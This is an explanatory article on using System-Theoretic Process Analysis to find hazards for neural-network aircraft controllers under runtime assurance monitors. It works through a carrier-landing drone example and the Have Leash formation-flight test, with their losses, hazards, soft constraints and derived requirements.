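# Hazard analysis with STPA for neural-network controllers under runtime assurance

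## How STPA and runtime assurance work

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the work of finding how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the theory behind it on the view that accidents come from inadequate control and can happen even when every part works. Runtime assurance (RTA) is a design approach in which a monitor between a controller and the machine it steers changes or replaces any command that would make the machine unsafe.

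STPA and runtime assurance can be used together on machines steered by neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by a computer during training rather than by a programmer. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to a proposed flight test of such a network inside a runtime monitor, and described their work as the first of its kind.

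### Why a trained controller needs both

Engineers normally verify a controller by comparing it with its requirements. In conventional software, they can find the line of code that keeps two aircraft 500 feet apart. A trained network may keep the same distance, but no line in it states that figure, and nobody can identify which weights to change to make it 600. In their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) mention some notable work on provably safe networks but judge that the complexity of these controllers often rules out a rigorous guarantee.

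Testing alone does not fill the gap. Commercial aviation considers an event "extremely improbable" at a rate of one per billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying continuously would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, and even a billion hours without the event would be weak evidence for a rate that low. In their flight-test analysis, Hobbs and colleagues estimate that an autonomous controller may need hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Retraining changes the controller's weights, so in principle those hours would have to be flown again.

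With RTA, engineers have less to verify. They show that the monitor and its backup keep the machine safe whatever the network commands, and they don't need to repeat the proof when the network changes. The tutorial cautions that although RTA raises confidence in safety, engineers still need some confidence in the network itself.

RTA provides no way to discover which limits matter. Its monitor enforces only the limits that engineers give it, so if nobody thought of the lead aircraft's jet wash, the monitor will let the network fly through it. STPA is a procedure for finding those limits, and it gives each one a reason that a reviewer can follow. Engineers cannot write the resulting prohibitions into a trained network as they would into a program, but the monitor can enforce them.

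### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which is a set of assumptions about why accidents happen. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) treats safety as enforcing constraints on how a system behaves, such as keeping the pressure in a reactor below a certain value. A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders will not accept, and it happens when interactions among the system's parts break such a constraint.

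STPA models a system as feedback loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person, a program or a company's management, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a process model, which is its internal representation of the process. A pilot's process model is a mental picture, while a program's may be only the values of a few variables. When the process model is wrong, the controller can issue a command that suits the modeled situation but is disastrous in the real one.

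The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe, is a standard example of an accident in which the sensors, software and engines all did what their designers specified. The software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the landing legs. According to the STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018), the legs unfolded during the descent, as planned, and the movement produced a false signal in the very sensitive sensors. Engineers expected this effect, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because nobody expected the software to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The program registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) adds in *STPA Introduction* that the vibration was within the design specification and that the lander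 hit the ground at 50 miles an hour.

Older methods of hazard analysis start from failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects. In a fault tree, they start with the accident and work back through the failures that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR and combining their probabilities. Leveson and Thomas accept that these methods suit electromechanical equipment, whose parts behave much the same alone as together and fail at measurable rates. Software has no such rate. A requirement that an aircraft lose all its wheel braking on fewer than five flights in ten million makes sense for pipes and valves with a known history, but is much harder to apply to the program that operates them. Thomas adds that a chain of failures leaves out feedback loops and the reasoning that led a person or a program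 to act. An FMEA of the lander might have listed a dead leg sensor and a stuck one, but the sensors that led to its loss were neither dead nor stuck.

In STAMP, component failure is still one of several causes of accidents. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, make the stronger claim that in the many comparisons so far, STPA found everything the older methods found and more.

### The four steps of STPA

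In a 2024 teaching example, *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas apply the method to a drone that lands itself on an aircraft carrier, such as the X-47B, an experimental US Navy drone. Onboard software flies the approach and can wave off (abort the landing). A remote operator supervises the software and can force a landing. The analysts want to know how the drone could wave off when it no longer has the fuel to do so.

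STPA begins by identifying losses, hazards and safety constraints. The stakeholders name the losses, which can include a failed mission or a damaged reputation as well as injury. The analysts then identify hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to be something the designers can influence, so a storm is not a hazard, though an aircraft's exposure to the storm may be. A hazard also must not name a component, because "brake failure" would assume one cause before the analysts have looked for others. They advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition the system must satisfy. A second kind of constraint states what must happen if prevention fails. For example, if aircraft come too close, something must detect it and keep them from colliding.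 Much of what a runtime monitor does is meant to satisfy constraints of this second kind.

Bowers and Thomas start their analysis with the drone's commands, but the results of the earlier STPA steps are easy to fill in. The loss to prevent is the loss of the aircraft, and the hazard is that the drone is in the air with too little fuel to land.

Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, the commands that run down and the feedback that runs up. Vertical position shows authority, so here the operator is at the top, the onboard software in the middle and the physical aircraft at the bottom. The diagram shows functions rather than wiring, and a command arrow doesn't mean that the command will be obeyed. The diagram is useful even before the analysis proper, because a controller's responsibilities determine the feedback it needs. For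 example, if the operator must force a landing when the software is about to abort wrongly, the operator has to know that an abort is coming. The diagram therefore needs a feedback arrow from the software to the operator for this information, and if the arrow is missing, that is already a finding.

In the third step the analysts take each command in turn and look for unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a command that leads to a hazard in a stated context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types and call the list provably complete. An aircraft's automatic brake can illustrate all of them:

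- the controller does not give the command, as when the brake does not come on during the landing roll;
- it gives the command where it should not, as when the brake comes on during a normal takeoff;
- it gives the command too early, too late or out of order, as when the brake comes on too long after touchdown;
- it stops the command too soon or keeps it up too long, as when the brake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

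A well-formed UCA has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and a link to the hazard. For example, the drone's software (controller) provides (type) a wave-off (command) when fuel is too low (context), which leads to the hazard of a drone with no fuel to land. The context is essential because a wave-off is unsafe only under some conditions; engineers would not have included a command that was always unsafe. The context must state the actual conditions, and the next step deals with errors in the controller's model of them. Human controllers have UCAs too. For example, the operator does not force a landing when fuel is too low.

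The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which describe how each UCA could occur or how a safe command could be sent but never take effect. The analysts work backwards from the command through the decision and the process model to the feedback. In the example, the software waved off because its process model indicated that the crosswind was too high to land, and its rule in that case was to wave off at once. It had no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site because the designers had considered one redundant. Instead, it inferred the crosswind from the drone's sideslip, the angle between the direction of its nose and its motion through the air, while the drone was still at altitude, where the wind can differ from the wind at the deck.

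The operator, by contrast, could see that fuel was low and had a report that the crosswind at the surface was acceptable. The software had confirmed the landing, but the confirmation did not take crosswind into account. The operator reasonably concluded that the drone would land, so did not force it to. The software then aborted the landing without warning. The operator would naturally request the landing again, and the software would abort again, with less fuel left each time.

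The sideslip reading was correct, the program followed its rule, and the operator drew a sensible conclusion from the information on the screen. An engineer who checked each part separately would find no failures.

Bowers and Thomas list the design flaws that the scenarios expose. Turned round in the way the handbook prescribes, the results become requirements:

| Result of the analysis | In the carrier example | Requirement |
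|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The drone is in the air with too little fuel to land | The drone must land while it has the fuel |
| UCA of the software | It waves off when fuel is too low | It must not wave off when fuel is too low |
| UCA of the operator | The operator does not force a landing when fuel is too low | The operator must force a landing in that condition |
| Loss scenario for the software | It infers crosswind at the deck from sideslip at altitude | It must receive a crosswind measurement from the landing site |
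| Loss scenario for the operator | The landing confirmation leaves out crosswind | The confirmation must cover every condition that triggers a wave-off, and a warning must precede any abort |

Each requirement traces back to a scenario, each scenario to a UCA, each UCA to a hazard and each hazard to a loss. If the designers later add or remove a wind sensor, they can see which parts of the safety argument depend on it. Thomas uses the same chain to derive operating procedures and test cases.

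The requirements can also conflict. A drone that must never wave off when low on fuel will land even if people are on the deck. STPA reveals such conflicts, but the designers still have to decide which danger takes precedence. Bowers and Thomas list the example's ranking of crosswind against low fuel as one of its flaws.

### How a network learns to control

The software in the carrier example follows a written rule, so an analyst can read it and ask where its crosswind figure comes from. A trained network has no such rule. When Bowers and Thomas analysed a real drone flown by networks, they treated the networks as a black box that could do anything at any time. The third step of STPA works as well as before on a black box, because it examines the command and its context. The fourth step is less informative, because the best available explanation for a network's command may be its training.

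In the aircraft work, the network is usually trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with numerical rewards. Hobbs and colleagues describe the version they planned to use for a wingman aircraft that joins another in formation. At fixed time steps, the network receives the aircraft's state, or sensor readings of it, and computes a command. A simulator calculates the aircraft's new state and returns it with a reward, a number that is high for what the designers want and low for what they do not. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make commands that led to high rewards more likely. After thousands to millions of repetitions, the network has a policy, a mapping from states or sensor readings to commands.

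Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses two networks. The actor represents the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect. The algorithm uses this estimate to measure whether a command turned out better or worse than expected. It is called "proximal" because it restrains how far a single update can move the policy. Once training ends, engineers normally fix the weights, and the actor alone controls the aircraft, taking in the state and outputting a command many times a second.

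A penalty in the reward discourages an action without forbidding it, so a network that has learned to keep its distance in almost every simulated case may still close in on the next aircraft in a case that was not in its training. The simulator also only approximates real flight. Bowers and Thomas list the move from simulation to real flight among their safety considerations, along with the difficulty of explaining what the network does.

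### Runtime assurance and its kinds

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over the Arizona desert. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with this incident. The controller was human, but the arrangement would have been the same for a neural network, because the monitor's design does not depend on how the controller reaches its commands.

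Runtime assurance descends from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a switch between a complex, high-performance controller and a simple, high-assurance one, which gives the system the features of the first and the safety of the second. A Simplex design has a primary controller, which may be a neural network, and a backup controller that always has a safe response ready. A monitor checks the machine's state and the primary controller's commands against safety limits. Decision logic then selects which controller's command reaches the machine.

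The monitor must intervene while recovery is still possible. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Engineers therefore work with the safe set, the states from which some permitted command can keep the system within its constraints indefinitely. They can compute this set in advance, but the computation soon becomes intractable for complicated machines. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the present state during operation and intervene when the simulated path is close to violating a constraint. Auto GCAS uses this second method, comparing a projected recovery with a profile of the terrain plus a margin. The method depends on the forecast, which becomes less reliable the further ahead it reaches.

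Switching RTA hands control to the backup controller when a limit is near or crossed. It is comparatively simple, and people can learn to expect a fixed manoeuvre such as "wings level, pull up". It can also be abrupt, and if control passes back and forth near a limit, the commands may chatter and wear out the actuators.

Filtering RTA changes a command only as much as safety requires. If the network commands a turn that would bring the wingman too close, the filter might allow most of the turn. The filter commonly finds the smallest sufficient change with a barrier function, a function of the state that is zero or more inside the safe set. The intervention is smoother, but it requires more computation and more mathematics that must be correct.

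Hobbs and colleagues list latched RTA as a further category in their flight-test analysis. A latched system keeps control until it meets a stated release condition, whereas an unlatched one gives control back as soon as the danger passes. The tutorial treats latching as an optional property of a switching design, which seems clearer. Auto GCAS is latched and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other latched designs keep control until a person investigates the problem and resets the system.

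Engineers can also run the monitor during training. The network then explores without crashing its simulated aircraft, but it may learn to depend on the monitor.

### The monitor is a controller too

In STAMP, a monitor that can overrule a pilot or a network is a controller, because it sends commands, receives feedback and has a process model. All four types of UCA therefore apply to it, as Auto GCAS illustrates. If Auto GCAS does not pull up when the ground is close, the aircraft crashes. If it pulls up during aerial refuelling, it endangers two aircraft, so its requirements forbid activation then. If it acts too early, it takes control from a pilot who is already handling the situation. A 1995 study measured when pilots would pull up, and the designers then counted a recovery as nuisance-free only if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system must also end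 the manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

The high-level requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of precedence, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A false alarm can thus lead to deaths later through a human decision that the monitor's logic does not cover.

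Bad feedback can make a monitor dangerous more directly. With a faulty navigation unit, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers added integrity checks. But a safeguard can also cause a loss without any fault. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers are dangerous in the air, so the system blocked the pilots' command to deploy them unless switches showed weight on the wheels. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

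Leveson gives a similar account of the 2014 explosion at the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. An automatic protection system worked as designed and shut the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas building up in the reactor, and the pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it.

The handbook therefore tells analysts to record a UCA even where a safeguard is meant to catch it, because in the worst case the safeguard may not work or may not be enough. For a network inside a runtime monitor, this means assuming that the monitor might miss something when analysing the network, and also analysing how the monitor itself might cause a crash. The same diagram should include the people involved, because a pilot who can switch the monitor off, or who must take over when it disengages, needs to know at each moment whether the network or the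 monitor is flying the aircraft.

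## A formation-flight test: losses, hazards and the control structure

Hobbs and colleagues used STPA to analyse Have Leash, a proposed flight test in which a neural network would steer one aircraft into formation with another. They did the analysis before anyone had built the system, to find out what the design would have to do, so their results are hazards, constraints and requirements rather than measurements. Several people and two automatic monitors would share authority over the network's aircraft, and the analysis shows them all in one diagram.

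### The proposed test

A human pilot flies the lead aircraft through planned manoeuvres. The second aircraft, the wingman, starts some distance away and performs a rejoin, in which it closes in and takes up an assigned place in formation. That place is a point that moves with the lead, at a set distance and angle from its tail. The rejoin succeeds if the wingman stays close enough to the point for a minimum time. While the network flies the wingman, a filtering RTA keeps it a minimum distance from the lead and inside a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross.

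The wingman stands in for a drone but carries at least a safety pilot and a test pilot or engineer. The safety pilot flies it to the test range and can take control at any moment. The test pilot or engineer switches the network and RTA on for each planned trial and off afterwards. The analysis covers only the time between switching them on and switching them off.

Hobbs and colleagues considered two aircraft for the test: the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 owned by the US Air Force, and a Learjet owned by the test company Calspan. Both can imitate the handling of other aircraft and already have an envelope protection monitor (EPM), which returns control to the safety pilot when an experiment exceeds limits such as those on speed, load and attitude. These limits are tighter than the aircraft's own, which leaves the pilot room to recover.

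The plan tests the RTA separately from the network. Some flights would use a scripted controller in place of the network to see whether the RTA prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside the geofence. Others would evaluate one network trained without RTA and another trained with it. At first, a simulator on the ground can send the wingman the position of an imaginary lead aircraft, so that early mistakes cannot cause a collision with a real one.

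### What the earlier analyses supplied

In Have Raider, a predecessor to Have Leash, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School planned and flew a test of an autonomous wingman. The wingman rejoined and held formation using a conventional control algorithm, with no neural network. Both aircraft carried mid-air collision avoidance software, but it only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the main protection.

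Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, wrote an STPA safety plan for this test to compare with the students' own. The students had spent about ten hours on their plan, which listed one hazard, a mid-air collision, and three causes: aircrew error, a software error and loss of visual contact. Montes spent about 60 hours and listed four hazards, 392 UCAs and 46 precautions, 28 of which were not in the students' plan.

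One new precaution concerned the panel on which the wingman's crew entered its vertical offset from the lead. The panel required an extra digit, and a pilot who left it out would get a tenth of the intended safety buffer. Another precaution concerned the lead pilot's push-button requests for a formation change. The lead pilot had no display confirming that the wingman had received them.

The comparison shows that STPA produced more findings, but not that it would have prevented an accident. Montes thought a more formal method could have merged some of the UCAs. The students' plan contained a minimum height above the ground that the STPA plan lacked.

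Two other studies dealt with teams of piloted and unpiloted aircraft in general. *Early Safety Analysis of Manned-Unmanned Team System* (2018), by Feron, Cargal and colleagues including Hobbs, divided a generic mission into eight phases and analysed it with STPA. Robertson's 2019 master's thesis, *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*, extended that work to surveillance and air combat. Neither study considered a monitor that overrides a neural network.

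Hobbs and colleagues took their first three hazards from this body of work. Montes had listed loss of separation from other aircraft, closeness to terrain, loss of stable flight and departure from the test area. Have Leash combines the first two. Like the teaming studies, it also uses a single diagram of the whole system and a written account of the operation to guide the analysis.

### Five losses and six hazards

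The stakeholders in Have Leash want to avoid five losses:

1. death or injury of a person;
2. damage to property on the ground;
3. damage to an aircraft or its destruction;
4. the consequences of entering prohibited airspace;
5. failure to achieve the mission's goals.

The third matters more than usual because the test aircraft are one of a kind, and losing one would also prevent tests of other technologies. The hazards, their constraints and the losses they lead to are as follows:

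| Hazard | Safety constraint | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| H1. The aircraft violates minimum separation from other aircraft or terrain | It must keep the minimum separation from other aircraft and objects | 1, 2, 3 |
| H2. The aircraft loses control | It must maintain control | 1, 2, 3 |
| H3. The aircraft leaves the allowable airspace | It must not leave the allowable airspace | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| H4. The aircraft manoeuvres so aggressively that it harms the safety pilot or exceeds structural limits | It must stay within the limits of pilot and structure | 1, 2, 3 |
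| H5. The aircraft does not keep its data until someone can offload them | It must store the data properly until then | 5 |
| H6. The aircraft does not carry out the planned operations | It must carry them out | 5 |

H4 came from the requirement that Auto GCAS do no harm. A monitor could prevent a collision by commanding a turn so violent that it injures the pilot or bends the airframe. With only the first three hazards, an analyst might record that turn as a success.

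Hobbs and colleagues describe H5 and H6 as new to their research. A flight test exists to produce data, so a flight that lands safely but records no data has failed. This also affects safety directly, because the crew must repeat the test and face its risks again. H6 covers flights that end before they produce any data. It also counts needless interventions against a monitor. Without H6, a monitor that stopped every test immediately would look safest.

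Both hazards have precedents in the *STPA Handbook*, whose sample hazards include a satellite that cannot collect scientific data and a drone that does not complete its surveillance mission. Montes had already listed lost test data as a loss, but gave it no hazard of its own, so it could arise only through events such as a near collision or a departure from the test area. The analysis therefore leaves out a recorder that fails on an otherwise uneventful flight.

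Analysts can easily overlook this kind of hazard. McCafferty and Bumgardner analysed a remotely piloted, 1:8.5-scale model of an Airbus A320 in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*. They included lost data in their list of losses from the start, but added failure to collect data to their hazards only in a later round.

The table does not link hazards H1 through H4 to failure of the mission, although a collision would certainly end the test. The handbook's example links a loss of separation to both loss of the mission and loss of life. The omission changes little here because the table already links those four hazards to deaths, but it would matter to anyone using the table to find everything that threatens the mission.

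### Constraints that may be broken for a while

Some situations in formation flight become dangerous only if they last. A wingman that crosses the lead's jet wash quickly may come to no harm, while one that stays in it may suffer excessive wear or lose control. Losing sight of the lead for a few seconds can also be safe. An ordinary safety constraint allows no such exceptions. Hobbs and colleagues therefore added soft safety constraints, which are desirable but not strictly enforced. They wrote four:

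- **Tail and nose separation.** Within 500 feet of the lead, measured horizontally, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. It should also stay behind a line running out sideways from the lead.
- **Altitude.** Within the same 500 feet, the wingman's nose should be at or below the lead's altitude, so that the safety pilot can see the lead.
- **Smooth flight.** Between 100 and 300 feet, the wingman should avoid abrupt turns, accelerations and climbs towards the lead, and should close the gap at less than 10 feet per second.
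- **Jet wash.** The wingman should stay 50 feet away from the path that the lead has flown in the past 60 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues call this an oversimplification that a better model may replace.

Each aircraft's position is measured from a reference point. The separation in the first constraint is the horizontal distance between the two reference points times the cosine of the aspect angle, minus the distance from the lead's reference point to its tail and the distance from the wingman's reference point to its nose. The aspect angle is zero when the wingman is directly behind the lead and 90 degrees when it is alongside. The nose distance is 25 feet for both candidate aircraft. If the tail distance is also 25 feet, a wingman 200 feet away at an aspect angle of 60 degrees has a separation of 200 × 0.5 − 25 − 25 = 50 feet, which is exactly the minimum. At 30 degrees and the same distance,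 the separation is about 123 feet.

The soft constraints become penalties in the network's reward during training. During flight, the RTA does not enforce them; the safety pilot watches for violations and decides whether to step in.

Standard STPA could express part of this idea with a UCA in which the network keeps up a command for too long and so holds the wingman in the jet wash. But unlike the soft constraints, that UCA would not give the people who train the network a quantity to penalise. The weakness of the soft constraints is that they set distances but no time limit on a violation, so the safety pilot has to judge in the air how long one may last.

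### Scenarios gathered before the analysis

The second addition is a list of 14 "common cause scenarios", which Hobbs and colleagues collected from interviews with stakeholders. They found it hard to tell whether some of the dangers people mentioned were hazards or causes of hazards, so they asked whether each one could cause a hazard already on their list. If it could, they recorded it as a scenario and linked it to those hazards.

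Five of the scenarios concern aircraft movement: one aircraft is on a collision course with another, the wingman manoeuvres in a way the lead does not expect, the wingman forces the lead off its path, an aircraft flies through another's jet wash, or an aircraft departs from its plan. Five concern missing information: an aircraft fails to detect another on a collision course, loses GPS, loses data or communication, has degraded communication, or loses its sensing. The remaining four are dangerous weather such as icing; a pilot who is distracted, overloaded or unconscious; a malicious actor who takes control of an aircraft; and a malicious actor who gains access to an aircraft's data.

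This is a modest contribution to the method. The handbook gives "operator is distracted" as an example of a cause that analysts mistake for a hazard, and leaves such causes to later steps. Most of the 14 would appear in those steps as loss scenarios or parts of them. The list also has separate entries for communication dropout and for lost or degraded communication, which overlap and lead to the same four hazards.

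Experts tend to mention specific dangers long before the analysts have a control structure to attach them to, so the list keeps a record of them. Analysts can later use it to check their work. For example, if the fourth step has produced no scenario involving a GPS dropout, they have probably missed something. However, the team may focus on the familiar problems in the list, when the purpose of working through every command is to find unfamiliar ones.

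### From the network to the airframe

The control structure has two levels. The upper one contains the ground station, the lead, the wingman and any other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues put the ground station at the top, the lead below it and the wingman at the bottom, because the lead would command the wingman in a future operation. In the test, however, the engineer aboard the wingman would choose the formation positions on the lead's behalf, and the ground station, the lead and the wingman could each stop the test. The wingman's safety pilot would have final authority over safety of flight, despite being near the bottom of the diagram.

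The lower level shows what happens inside the wingman. A command from the network takes this route:

1. The network reads the positions and motion of both aircraft and sends the RTA a desired command for pitch, roll, yaw and speed.
2. The RTA checks the command against the separation distance and the geofence, and filters it if necessary. If a fault prevents it from giving protection, it sends a fault signal instead.
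3. The control selector, a switch, receives the RTA's output on one side and the safety pilot's commands on the other. It sends one of the two to the airframe.
4. The airframe, which in this diagram includes the sensors and actuators, responds and reports its new state. The cycle then repeats.

The safety pilot and the EPM work in parallel with this chain. The EPM switches the selector to the pilot's input when the aircraft breaks one of its limits or when the pilot asks for control. Because the pilot's request passes through the EPM, a fault in that monitor could block a takeover the pilot requests as well as an automatic one.

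The people aboard also need to know what is controlling the aircraft. The RTA shows them whether it is active, intervening, off or faulty, and the EPM shows whether the pilot or the network has control. Hobbs and colleagues credit STPA with showing the need for six more signals. Two carry the crew's settings to the RTA and the network, and two show the crew the state of the network and of the selector. The last two send data from the network and the RTA to the recorder and are needed because lost data is a hazard.

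### Three protections and a shared source of information

Hobbs and colleagues count the filter, the EPM and the safety pilot as three forms of runtime assurance, all active at once. The filter handles only the geofence and separation from the lead. The EPM monitors the wingman's speed, roll, structural load, angle of attack and control-surface movement, but has no limit on the distance to the lead. The safety pilot monitors the soft constraints and backs up the filter on collisions and the geofence.

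The three protections provide fewer than three chances to prevent a collision. The network, the filter and the EPM all receive the same state reports from the airframe. If a report places the lead 300 feet farther away than it is, the network closes in, and the filter approves its commands because the separation appears adequate. The EPM does not react because the wingman is flying smoothly within its limits. The pilot's instruments may show the same wrong position.

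The pilot, however, can look out of the window, and Hobbs and colleagues treat this view as a separate source of truth for checking the instruments. This makes the second soft constraint, which requires the wingman to stay at or below the lead's altitude, more important than its name suggests. The safety pilot relies on that position to see the lead, so the only independent check on separation depends on a condition that no automatic system enforces. Flights with a simulated lead cannot show how well the check works, because there is no aircraft outside to see.

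### What the scope leaves out

Have Leash is a proof of concept, and Hobbs and colleagues state that its analysis covers only part of what an operational system would need. Their assumptions keep the test manageable, and each one also removes a group of scenarios:

- **Daylight and clear weather.** The analysis does not have to deal with darkness or cloud, in which the safety pilot could lose sight of the lead and with it the independent check on separation.
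- **Two aircraft in formation.** The filter never has to avoid one wingman without hitting another. If an outside aircraft comes close, the safety pilot takes over until it has gone, so the network and filter need not handle traffic either.
- **A predictable lead.** The lead flies a planned manoeuvre with limited deviation, and the wingman is responsible for avoiding it. This leaves out a lead that suddenly turns towards the wingman to escape some other danger.
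- **A minimum altitude.** The floor is meant to rule out collisions with the ground, although terrain remains in the wording of H1.
- **No adversary.** Jamming, false signals and attacks drop out. The two common cause scenarios about malicious actors therefore lie outside the conditions of the test.
- **A human aboard.** Every protection can hand over to a pilot when it fails. A real drone would have nobody in the cockpit to receive control, and its designers would need another answer for each of those failures.

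A further, catch-all assumption is that the human pilots will take control and end the test if conditions go beyond those foreseen. Hobbs and colleagues expect the pilots or the ground crew to notice such conditions. That is reasonable with attentive crews on a planned flight in good weather, but it leaves out the case in which everyone misunderstands the situation in the same way, as the operator and the software did in the carrier landing.

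## The formation-flight test: unsafe control actions and requirements

After drawing the control structure, Hobbs and colleagues tabulated UCAs, loss scenarios and requirements for each signal in it. Their tables contain 44 requirements for signals inside the wingman and about 40 more for the messages it receives from the lead. They call the tables work in progress and accept that other requirements might prevent the same UCAs.

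Each requirement has a label showing where it belongs in the diagram. RL2.W2.9, or W2.9 for short, is the ninth requirement on W2, the signal from the RTA to the control selector. "RL2" means the signal is on the lower level of the diagram, inside the wingman.

### Seven signals inside the wingman

The table follows one UCA on each signal through to its requirement:

| Signal | UCA | Loss scenario | Requirement |
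|---|---|---|---|
| W1, network to RTA | The network sends a command that would break separation, the geofence or an EPM limit | Its training did not consider the safety constraints | W1.1: train it with penalties for breaking soft constraints and EPM limits, or with RTA running, or both |
| W2, RTA to selector | The RTA sends an unsafe command | The aircraft's angle of attack is outside the range the RTA was built for | W2.1: the RTA must protect the aircraft throughout the range the EPM allows |
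| W3, selector to airframe | The selector sends a command that causes loss of control | The switch has a fault | W3.1: the selector should default to the safety pilot |
| W4, airframe to everyone aboard | The airframe reports a wrong state, and the network and RTA act on it | A sensor has an error | W4.1: the safety pilot must check the instruments and look outside |
| W5, pilot to selector | The pilot takes control too late | The pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the lead | W5.4: the pilot should end the test in that case |
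| W6, EPM to selector | The EPM does not switch to the pilot when it should | The EPM has a fault | W6.2: the EPM must inform the pilot and should default to pilot control |
| W8, EPM to pilot | The EPM shows the wrong status | The EPM has an error | W8.1: the crew must try to correct the error or follow a contingency plan |

W4 and W8 carry feedback rather than commands. The *STPA Handbook* reserves the term UCA for commands and treats bad feedback as a possible cause of a UCA, while Hobbs and colleagues apply the UCA types to feedback as well. This makes little difference to the results, because an analyst who follows the handbook should find the same problems one step later.

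The network can also send its command at the wrong moment if it falls out of sync with the airframe and the RTA, so W1.5 requires all three to be synchronized, for example by using the same clock. Under W1.4, which concerns the recorder, engineers have to find out on the flight hardware whether the network has time in each cycle both to compute its command and to save its data. The RTA and the selector have similar requirements because lost data is a hazard in this test.

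The RTA has the most requirements, 16, and many of them concern ways it could endanger the aircraft. It could receive a false position, or someone could enter the wrong geofence. It could also send a speed in feet per second to a selector that expects knots. If the selector treated a command for 500 feet per second, or 296 knots, as 500 knots, the requested speed would be almost 70 percent too high. W2.8 requires matching units, and W2.5 requires the units to be reasonably obvious to the person entering a distance. The RTA can also be late because it solves an optimisation problem in every cycle, so W2.12 limits the computation to part of the cycle.

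Some requirements leave designers a wide choice. For a fault in the RTA's computation, designers can satisfy W2.6 with a duplicate computation, a check on the result, or a safety pilot who is ready to take over, so they could meet it without changing the RTA. W3.5 requires the EPM and the safety pilot to catch unsafe commands that the RTA lets through. The EPM enforces no limit on distance to the lead, so W3.5 depends on the pilot to prevent a collision with the lead.

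The pilot also has UCAs. An impaired pilot might give a dangerous command, so W5.1 requires pilots to assess their health before the flight and end the network's control early if they suspect a problem. W5.3 suggests two to four redundant paths in case the pilot's commands do not reach the selector. W5.4 is harder to rely on because it depends on distracted pilots noticing that they are distracted. A pilot who does not know the limits of the RTA and EPM might take over too early and spoil a safe test, so W5.5 puts those limits in the briefing before every test.

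The EPM may also interrupt a test needlessly when the aircraft is close to a limit and its measurements are noisy. W6.1 and W6.3 therefore require the network and RTA to stay within the limits despite the noise. Neither requires a change to the EPM, such as waiting for several readings before it acts, possibly because the EPM comes with the test aircraft.

W8 concerns the EPM's display to the pilot. If the EPM has handed over control but the display does not show this, the pilot may not realise that the aircraft needs flying. W8.1 requires a correct display and a contingency plan for errors, but the plan helps only if somebody notices the error. The crew could compare the display with the selector's own status report, W14, though W8.1 does not require this.

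The tables for messages from the lead are more repetitive because Hobbs and colleagues consider what happens if almost any item in the lead's report, from its position to its fuel, is wrong or missing. They also found that if the lead's sensors update its position and velocity at different rates, a report can combine a new position with an old velocity, so RL1.5.3 requires the lead to sample everything at the same time step. RL1.5.5 forbids the wingman to move to an unsafe formation position, even on command. The radio also has requirements, since unnecessary talk can distract both pilots and block an important message.

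### Training, monitor and people

Jet wash shows how the requirements divide the work. W1.1 addresses it through training, and W2.9 excludes it from the RTA's scope and assigns it to the safety pilot. The RTA might even steer the wingman into the lead's wake to prevent a collision.

The training requirement is the weakest safeguard of the three because a penalty does not rule out a manoeuvre. W1.1 also allows a team to train with RTA running instead of penalties. A team that chose only this option would satisfy the requirement, but the network would learn nothing about jet wash, which its RTA does not recognise.

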